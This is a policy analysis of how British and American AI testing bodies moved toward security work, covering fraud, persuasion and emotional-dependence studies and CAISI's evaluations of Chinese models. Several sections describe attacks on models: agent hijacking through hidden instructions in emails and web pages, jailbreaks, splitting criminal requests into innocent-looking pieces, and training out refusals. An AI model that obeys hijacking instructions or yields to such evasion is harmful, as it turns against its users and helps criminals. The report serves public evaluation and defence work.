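DSIT still works on assurance, which means checking an AI system and telling customers or investors whether they can trust it. In September 2025 it published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to help private firms sell such checks. A statement to the UK Parliament that month listed the commitments, including a group to work towards an assurance profession, a skills framework, and an innovation fund. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, puts the fund at £11 million.

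In January 2026 the government gave £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, for a new Centre for AI Measurement. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes the centre as a central part of the fund. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, the laboratory and AISI together anchor the measurement side of the plan, so some of the work Kyle sent elsewhere may still involve AISI.

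This is far more money than the fairness challenge had, and the centre may produce good methods. But an assurance market supplies the checks that customers will pay for. An employer might well pay to learn whether its recruitment software breaks the Equality Act, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether a chatbot gives poorer teenagers worse career advice, because those teenagers are not its customers.

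### Fraud and child sexual abuse

Work on fraud benefited from the new remit. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, from July 2025, set out a programme of tests, expert attacks on models, and analysis of how people use them. The main published result is the institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from February 2026, which covers romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. Staff wrote long conversations in which a would-be criminal works through a plan step by step, and varied whether the criminal was an amateur, a technically skilled individual or an organised group. Law enforcement experts helped write the marking scheme.

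*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports more than 20,000 evaluations that the institute ran on 14 models. Of the responses, 88.5% scored low on whether they gave the criminal something usable, and 67.5% scored low on whether they beat an ordinary web search. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. Bigger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to criminals. The paper concluded that current risks from text models were "relatively minimal", but that breaking a request into innocent-looking pieces got more help than asking openly.

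That reassurance covers only text, because the institute did not test voices, images or video here. A scammer who pretends to be a chief executive on the phone, for example, needs a cloned voice.

Child sexual abuse material is a different case because nobody could test for it directly. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that British law makes it a crime to create such images, even in a safety test. Developers and charities had to rely on indirect methods. In November 2025 the government introduced a legal change that will let it authorise a few organisations to run direct tests under strict conditions. The institute helped shape the law and is working with the Home Office on the conditions. In December it published a safety protocol with Thorn, a child protection organisation, for developers and for the websites that host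 models.

A body with "safety" in its name could have done this work too. But the Home Office is a natural partner for a tester whose remit includes crime, and the institute had published nothing on the subject before its remit changed.

### Persuasion and misinformation

The institute's research on persuasion is much larger than anything it did on society when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, with more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 political issues. Participants gave their view on an issue, discussed it with a model, and gave their view again.

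Larger models were more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, adds that further training aimed at persuasion mattered more than size, and that small open models trained this way could rival much larger ones. A campaign or a foreign government therefore doesn't need the best model to persuade people. Some methods that made models more persuasive, especially telling them to fill the conversation with facts, also made them less accurate.

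In a second line of research, the institute studied whether chatbots mislead people who are just looking things up. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, which the institute estimates is 13% of eligible voters. It then ran randomised trials in which some people used conversational AI and others searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount.

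These results conflict less than they might seem to, because the persuasion experiments tested how far a model can move people when someone wants it to, while the voter trials tested ordinary questions. The AI Security Institute notes that other studies have found a worse effect on misinformation and treats the matter as open. Neither line of research measures what happens when someone floods social media with generated falsehoods, which is why testing for misinformation continued only "in part". The institute's *Our Research Agenda* of May 2025 lists the mass spread of AI-generated content among the risks the institute hopes to model.

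That agenda also shows how the work survived. One of its six risk areas, "human influence", covers persuasion, deception and emotional attachment. The stated concern is that AI could manipulate large groups of people and cause social instability. A study of chatbots and political opinions fits easily within a security remit when it is described that way. Discrimination, which is harder to present as a threat to the state, is not one of the six areas.

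### Emotional dependence

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) fits the security label least well of the institute's societal studies, and is probably the best of them. It examined what happens to people who talk every day to an AI that acts like a friend. Several of the researchers work at AISI, including Christopher Summerfield, who had led its societal research since early 2024.

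The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior such as joking, claiming feelings and showing an interest in the user. Adding this "steering vector" to the model's activity makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder. The researchers made five versions of the model by scaling the vector by different numbers between −1 and +1.

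They then assigned each of 2,026 UK adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, so that the researchers could isolate the effect of repeated use.

After one session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. About half of that change came from people tiring of the friendly versions, and the rest from people warming to the cold ones. Attachment to the friendly versions grew, however. People using them reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt about 10 points better understood. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

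Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in addictions the two don't always match. Kirk and colleagues found an early and mild form of that pattern. The effects were modest, but participants had short, assigned conversations, whereas a lonely person may choose to spend hours with a companion app. The experiment may well understate the effects on heavy users, though it can't show that.

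The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, which is where ordinary products are heading. Developers often train models on people's immediate reactions, but the researchers found that these reactions faded.

The Trends Report also includes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, in which 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. (The report's summary gives the 33% figure as "over a third".) When the companion service Character.AI went down one day in June, posts in its Reddit community rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, and many users described anxiety or lost sleep. People who post during an outage are not typical users, so the posts are weak evidence of how many users are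 dependent.

In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a member of the institute's team, says its research on human influence has involved nearly 100,000 participants. The work has continued in 2026 with a study of how the wording of a question affects flattery by models and a test of whether models admit to being AI when asked. The institute has also paid for research elsewhere, including the survey of 2,000 adults behind the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*.

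Regardless of remit, a four-week trial with thousands of people is hard to run before a model's release. Even the 30 days of early access that Trump's June 2026 order encourages would barely cover the conversations, let alone the analysis.

### The American side

The US centre had done less societal testing to begin with. In late 2024 it published two joint evaluations with the UK institute, one of an Anthropic model and one of an OpenAI model. Both tested dangerous capabilities and safeguards, not discrimination or emotional effects. In the four-way sorting, nearly all the harms in the table count as "never tested" by the US centre.

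NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that helps organisations decide which risks to look for and how to manage them. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Companies can still run a test after guidance stops mentioning its topic, but their compliance staff may lose a way to justify testing that colleagues would rather skip. The framework also separately lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as a feature of trustworthy AI, and the plan did not name that for removal. A company could still cite that feature when testing recruitment software for discrimination.

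NIST's closest equivalent to the British societal research was ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which it announced in 2024. ARIA was meant to test AI applications with ordinary users as well as in the laboratory. Its pilot used harmless stand-ins for real risks. In one scenario, an application had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot, which stood in for keeping sensitive information private. The pilot was a trial of methods and produced no findings about societal harm. None of the five priorities that NIST listed for the US centre in March 2026 resembles ARIA.

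The security framing does not explain the American changes well. In March 2025, three months before Lutnick renamed the institute, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The administration objected to the subjects it removed, and it did not need to call the institute a security body to remove them. It later included one kind of political influence in the security remit, Chinese state narratives in Chinese models.

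### What the critics objected to

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* collected the first British reactions. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, complained that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed, and said it was unclear whether the government still planned to address them outside the AI Security Institute. He also pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI.

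Birtwistle has turned out to be largely right about bias. The main programme Kyle named was about to end, and the remaining assurance work is mostly an attempt to build an industry. Birtwistle's fear about the wider range of harms has not come true so far, since the institute's research on persuasion and emotional dependence grew.

Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact worried instead that if government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. The institute's tests of persuasion and dependence don't address this concern, because they measure how a finished model affects people.

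The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation sometimes grouped with these critics, made almost the opposite objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, worried that security testing would not be strict enough, and did not complain about lost work on bias. Her concern was the use of frontier models in defence, where attackers might exploit their weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the testing institute might investigate this, but warned against superficial checks that would give such systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She also wanted testing insulated from partnerships with industry. The testing institute's dependence on developers' goodwill gives her concern some force.

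### Whether others are better placed

The government's reply to Birtwistle is that others should handle these harms. This is a strong argument for discrimination, which is already illegal and which Britain's equality and data protection regulators can address. The harm also depends heavily on where someone uses a model. In the Coefficient test, the same model's preferences changed from one job to the next, so a regulator examining a recruitment system in use may learn more than a tester examining the model behind it.

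Academics have also tested bias on a larger scale than the British government ever did. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment that used about 361,000 fictitious CVs to test five well-known models. The models favoured women and disadvantaged black men with identical qualifications. Kearns's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports on another study, in which models rated women and people of colour above white men. The two studies agree about women but seem to disagree about black men, which differences between the models or the tasks could easily explain. A public tester could check this by running the same test on every major release, whereas researchers usually have little reason to repeat a study they have published.

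*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, surveyed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 evaluations done after release. Developers' reporting on social impacts was thin, and their reporting on bias had declined. Academics, charities and other outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. So the government is right that others do this work, but most of them start only after the model's release. The UK institute is one of the few outsiders that can start before then.

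Courts act even later, because somebody first has to suffer harm, realise that an AI system caused it, and prove it. DSIT itself reported that the secrecy of many commercial CV tools makes it hard to explain or challenge their decisions. A rejected applicant who can't see how the software ranked them will struggle to bring a case unless somebody has already tested it.

The reply is weakest on child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online, counted 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the charity links the rise to the spread of open-source video models, but cautions that the count also depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. According to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, the combined total of images and videos rose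 by only 14%, to 8,029. If that total includes those videos, still images fell by about a third, and much of the change was a shift from still images to video.

Academics and charities would have committed a crime by testing a video model directly, and courts could only punish offenders afterwards, so the people who were supposed to be better placed could do very little. The security remit did not cause this gap, and the AI Security Institute has since helped to close it. Testing would not have stopped every offender, because, as the institute warns, offenders can modify an open-weight model once they have it. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the problem needs to be found before release, and the old law allowed nobody in Britain to look for it directly at that stage.

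## Testing rival countries' models

Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and nobody can recall them after release, so governments treat them as a security problem too. Between September 2025 and September 2026 the US centre published six evaluations of Chinese models, all under its second name, CAISI. If the security framing biases testing against rivals, the bias should be clearest in these reports, because the centre has to judge Chinese products while promoting American ones.

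### The DeepSeek evaluation

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the US centre tested R1 within a week, when it was still called a "safety" institute. The results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. In July the AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models, so the new mandate had more effect on publication than on the choice to test.

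On 30 September CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

Two of the main findings concern hijacking and jailbreak attacks. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. In a jailbreak, the user words a harmful request to get around the model's refusal. The table lists the headlines beside figures from the full report, as quoted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship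 and Cost Concerns*.

| Headline | Figures behind it |
| --- | --- |
| Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey a hijacker | V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts in one set of tests, the leading US model in none |
| R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | US reference models answered 8% |
| One US model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance | GPT-5-mini against V3.1, averaged over 13 benchmarks |
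| DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | V3.1 did so in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, US models in 2% to 3% |

The fourfold figure depends heavily on language. For V3.1, the ratio is four in Chinese (12% against 3%) but about two in English (5% against 2% or 3%). The fourfold figure covers all three DeepSeek models, and R1-0528 probably raised it, since the centre later called that model the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

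The ratio is also large because the American rate is small. Someone using V3.1 in English would get two or three extra misleading answers per hundred, and only on subjects like those in the test, which used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The jailbreaking and hijacking gaps, by contrast, are large in absolute terms too.

### Which models get a report

The Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and the evaluations it has published since have been of Chinese models. American models are included for reference. The reports explain in some detail how the Chinese models fail, but mostly show just that the American models did better.

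Some of this has an innocent explanation. The centre needs permission to test a closed model, and a company that expects an unflattering public report may refuse. But gpt-oss is an American open-weight model, so the centre could have written a separate report on it without anyone's permission.

### Reference models and access

The choice of reference model affects the result at least as much. CAISI reprinted eight of its capability scores in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The scores compare DeepSeek V3.1 with each of three American models.

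| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
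| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight tests, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss, the only other open-weight model in the comparison, on six. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers would have learned from these scores that the Chinese model was usually better than gpt-oss, except at hacking. The centre's summary instead compares the best American model with the best DeepSeek model.

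In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford complains that the centre compared DeepSeek with no other open models. He has a stake in the argument because he develops open models with their restrictions removed. He is wrong that there were no other open models, since the comparison included gpt-oss, but he is right that it left out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models. Including them would have helped to show whether weak safeguards are specific to Chinese models or common to open-weight models.

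Access conditions can also bias a comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest account of them, in testing a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For the capability tests, CAISI had the filters on closed American models switched off, and the Chinese models had none, so the comparison was fair. For the safeguard tests, the American models' filters were on, while the Chinese models ran as weights alone, without filters.

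That second comparison sets a finished product against a component. It is useful to a hospital that installs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which gets no filters unless it adds them, but the centre warns that Z.ai's own online service might give different results. The comparison is even less useful for judging deliberate misuse, because anyone with a model's weights can train out its refusals, including those of gpt-oss. The centre therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model.

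### What the tests ask

In 2025, American models had their largest lead in software engineering and hacking. Testing other skills would produce a different ranking. The University of Hong Kong's business school tested reasoning in Chinese and ranked Doubao 1.5 Pro Thinking, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, first with a score of 93, just ahead of GPT-5. Both rankings can be correct, because a Hong Kong bank and an American software company need different things from a model.

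Hartford also objects to the centre's private benchmarks because outsiders cannot check them. This is a real drawback, but keeping questions private guards against the inflated scores that worried Scale when it built DualChem. V4 Pro, a later DeepSeek model, did worse on several of the centre's unpublished tests than its public scores suggested. The best compromise would be for a second government to run the private tests and report whether its results match.

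### How officials described the results

Commerce Secretary Lutnick introduced the 2025 evaluation by saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Neither statement follows from the measurements. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on every benchmark in the table above, but by only 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro. The centre had tested three models from one Chinese company, which does not justify a warning about foreign AI in general, since that includes British and French models.

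The announcement also listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but it reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. According to Ticong, the full report found that in its first four weeks, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month.

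An analyst at the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) drew a different lesson from the same figures. His *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) noted near parity in science and mathematics and "dramatic progress" despite American export controls, and concluded that the controls were too weak. The report contained evidence both for the claim Lutnick needed, that DeepSeek was far behind, and for the one FDD needed, that it was catching up.

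Lutnick's version spread more widely. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and a consultant who called Chinese models "Huawei on steroids". Hartford points out that the report gave no evidence of backdoors, which readers would not have guessed from the official statements.

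### Political slant as foreign influence

The Action Plan that prompted the DeepSeek evaluation also told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risks. Two months later, NIST's testing centre published a count of "inaccurate and misleading" statements by AI models. The count was part of a test of foreign influence, and the administration evidently did not object to measuring political slant in Chinese products.

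The slant itself is real, and several independent groups have found it:

- *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) put 1,200 questions in three language versions to R1 and to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and found much more Chinese state propaganda in R1's answers. An American model did part of the scoring, with human annotators as a check.
- China Media Project (2025) reported data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled version DeepSeek had released up to then, which fits the US centre's own finding.
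- CEIAS, a European research institute, asked about human rights and opposition movements in other countries. Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whatever the country. The share with significant party framing was 24% in English and reached 59% when the language changed.
- Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove the slant.

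The CEIAS result suggests that the American test was too narrow, because it covered only China. The language of the questions matters just as much. When the US centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The centre had enlarged its question set, so these scores are not comparable with those of September 2025. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says the centre has found that alignment with the party deepens with every new Chinese model, in English and other languages as well as Mandarin. The Kimi result contradicts that, and the centre's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and the newer Kimi K3 contain no narrative test.

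The best argument that political training is a matter for a security body comes from a finding by the company CrowdStrike, which Just Security reports. DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. That would make political training a direct risk to people who never ask the model about politics. None of the US centre's published tests checks for this effect.

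American models answer the same questions about China in the narrative test, but, as Hartford points out, no equivalent test checks whether they repeat their own government's misleading claims. Such a test would ask every model about American wars, elections and foreign policy in several languages, and score the answers on whether they repeat inaccurate claims by American officials. The Commerce Department is badly placed to run it because its staff would have to list their own government's inaccurate claims, but another country's institute could do so.

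Studies that treat both countries' models alike tend to produce less clear-cut results. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. For a model unaffected by language, the figure would be near 50%. State media may therefore be influencing American models through their training text. Testers who look for foreign influence mainly in foreign models would be slow to find this.

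CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* tested DeepSeek-V3 on more than 400 crisis scenarios and warned that it had a troubling preference for escalation, as did another Chinese model, Qwen2. But DeepSeek's answers also resembled those of Google's Gemini, and its recommendations to particular countries were statistically indistinguishable from those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 70B. If the study had left out the American models, the preference for escalation would have looked specific to Chinese models.

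### How the centre measures ability

By 2026 the US centre was reporting less about ratios and more about how far behind the Chinese models were. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, CAISI (2026) explained the method, which it adapted from item response theory, a way of scoring school and psychological tests. Models take the place of students and benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. The chance *p* that a model solves a task is

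p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The centre finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ try the same task, the ratio of their odds is

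e^(θ₁ − δ) / e^(θ₂ − δ) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂).

Task difficulty cancels out in a comparison of two models, so one number describes the gap between them on every task. The centre puts θ on a scale where each 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the evaluation, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 12.5 times V4's (3^2.3). In its July reports, the centre equates 400 points with tenfold odds, which would make the ratio about 14, so the threefold figure is evidently rounded. Each score has a margin of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 10 and 16.

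Having 12.5 times the odds is very different from having 12.5 times the chance:

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Most of the benchmark scores suggest a smaller gap than this. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of success only about 4.5 times V4's. Much of the discrepancy arises because both models do well on the easy tasks, which brings their total scores closer together. For example, if V4 solved 95% of the easy half of a benchmark and 5% of the hard half, it would score 50%. With 12.5 times V4's odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all of the easy half and 40% of the hard half, and would score 70%.

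Rating ability with a single number also assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. V4 scored 199 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 overall, but slightly above it on four of the nine benchmarks in the results, three of them in mathematics. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of subjects. The centre gave equal weight to five domains, and the results list only one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, under abstract reasoning. V4 scored 46% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, so one test on which V4 did badly may have counted for as much as all the mathematics benchmarks combined.

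### How many months behind

The US centre turns a score into a lag by finding an American model of about the same ability and counting the months between the two releases. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was level with models much newer than GPT-5. The table compares these results with those for GLM-5.2, which the UK institute also tested.

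| Chinese model | Tests | American model of similar ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek's selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | US centre, overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US centre, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US centre, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK institute, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
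| GLM-5.2 | UK institute, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | About 7 months |

The same model can thus be measured as two months behind the frontier or eight, and GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Chinese progress between April and June may explain some of the drop from eight months to six, but the centre's list of benchmarks for GLM-5.2 no longer included ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test on which V4 had done very badly.

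The British results come closest to independently replicating the lag that the US centre measured. On short hacking tasks, AISI matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model as the US centre had. On AISI's longer ranges, the lag was almost twice as long, which suggests that the Chinese model was worse at sustaining a long attack. AISI also concluded that the gap was narrowing, because it had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

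A short lag between two models can still mean a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Claude Mythos Preview, announced only two months earlier, scored 57%. The frontier is moving fast enough that a four-month-old model can already be far behind.

### Evidence against simple bias

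The US centre's methods for testing V4 and GLM-5.2 suggest that it was trying to measure the models fairly, not just producing propaganda. It committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4's results. It ran the Chinese models on the settings their developers recommend, and repeated some of the developers' own tests to check its setup. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai and noted that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, so leaving the prompt out would have made the model look worse.

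A tester who fixes the benchmarks in advance can't pick favourable results afterwards, but can still choose subjects in which American companies are known to be strong. The centre does publish its formula, weights and computing budgets, so critics can at least see that choice and dispute it.

Some findings also favour Chinese developers. In 2025 the centre found one American model cheaper than DeepSeek. In 2026 it again looked for an American model of similar ability and price, chose GPT-5.4 mini, and found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than the American model, depending on the benchmark. The 2026 announcement, unlike the one in 2025, did not quote Lutnick.

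GLM-5.2 also did better than DeepSeek had on security. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It appeared to resist an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under a jailbreak. But it never refused when the centre simply gave it the tools and asked it to develop an attack, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. This mixed record weakens Lutnick's generalisation, since a weakness that one Chinese company had in 2025 was much less visible in another's model nine months later.

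American models also proved vulnerable in a contest with human attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and that they hijacked every model at least once. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest, and the US centre, the UK institute and several developers helped to analyse it.

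That doesn't make the DeepSeek finding wrong, because the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. But someone using the "12 times as likely" figure to choose a model should still expect a determined attacker to get through eventually, whichever one they pick. More capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was seldom true. A tester who uses only old, well-known attacks may therefore make models look safer than they are if their developers have already trained them against those attacks.

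### British tests of Chinese models

Kyle's promise that the UK institute would test models "wherever they come from" had little public result for more than a year. According to Just Security, the institute's publications covered only American systems until 2026, and its first standalone assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came in July of that year, 17 months after Kyle's letter.

Just Security complains that international testers scrutinised American models and gave China "a free pass". Hartford makes the opposite complaint. Both patterns have a practical cause in the testers' relationships with American developers. Those developers gave the UK institute early access to their models, so it had American models to write about. The US centre needs the developers' goodwill, so it writes public reports about companies whose goodwill it doesn't need.

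*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before its weights were due to be published. The testers used The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range on which UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
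| ExploitBench tasks where the model gained full control of the target | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 completed the network in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The joint text is drier than Lutnick's 2025 statement and reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2. But its main comparisons name the Chinese models and give only averages for the American ones, so a reader can't tell whether every American developer is ahead or just one or two.

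The British reports on Chinese models cover only cyberattacks. Kyle's promise has therefore led to useful results on that danger, but nothing comparable on how Chinese models persuade people or respond to emotionally dependent users, although the institute has the methods to test both.

Faster assessments are also less thorough. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release and published it nine days later. The Kimi K3 assessment was much faster, but its overall cyber score relied on a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. At that pace, testers would have time for little except ready-made benchmarks.

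### Chinese tests and Chinese replies

China has its own testers, who look for some different problems. The newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. All 15 made things up in more than 10% of cases on its hallucination test, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. For most users, hallucination is a bigger everyday danger than hijacking, and the American reports on Chinese models include no test for it.

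CAICT's wider benchmark has covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to Western worries about loss of control. The US centre hasn't tested Chinese models for either. But CAICT usually hides which model got which result, so buyers can't use its findings to avoid a bad model. Singapore's tests for leaks of sensitive information cover a failure that can happen without an attacker.

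Chinese commentators have mostly treated the American reports as political. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carried a translation of the think tank report containing the 72-hour proposal. Its Chinese introduction said that talk of security threats ultimately serves to lobby the American state to suppress China. The introduction was responding to a policy proposal and did not dispute any particular measurement.

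Chinese developers have responded more practically. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

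### How Congress used the results

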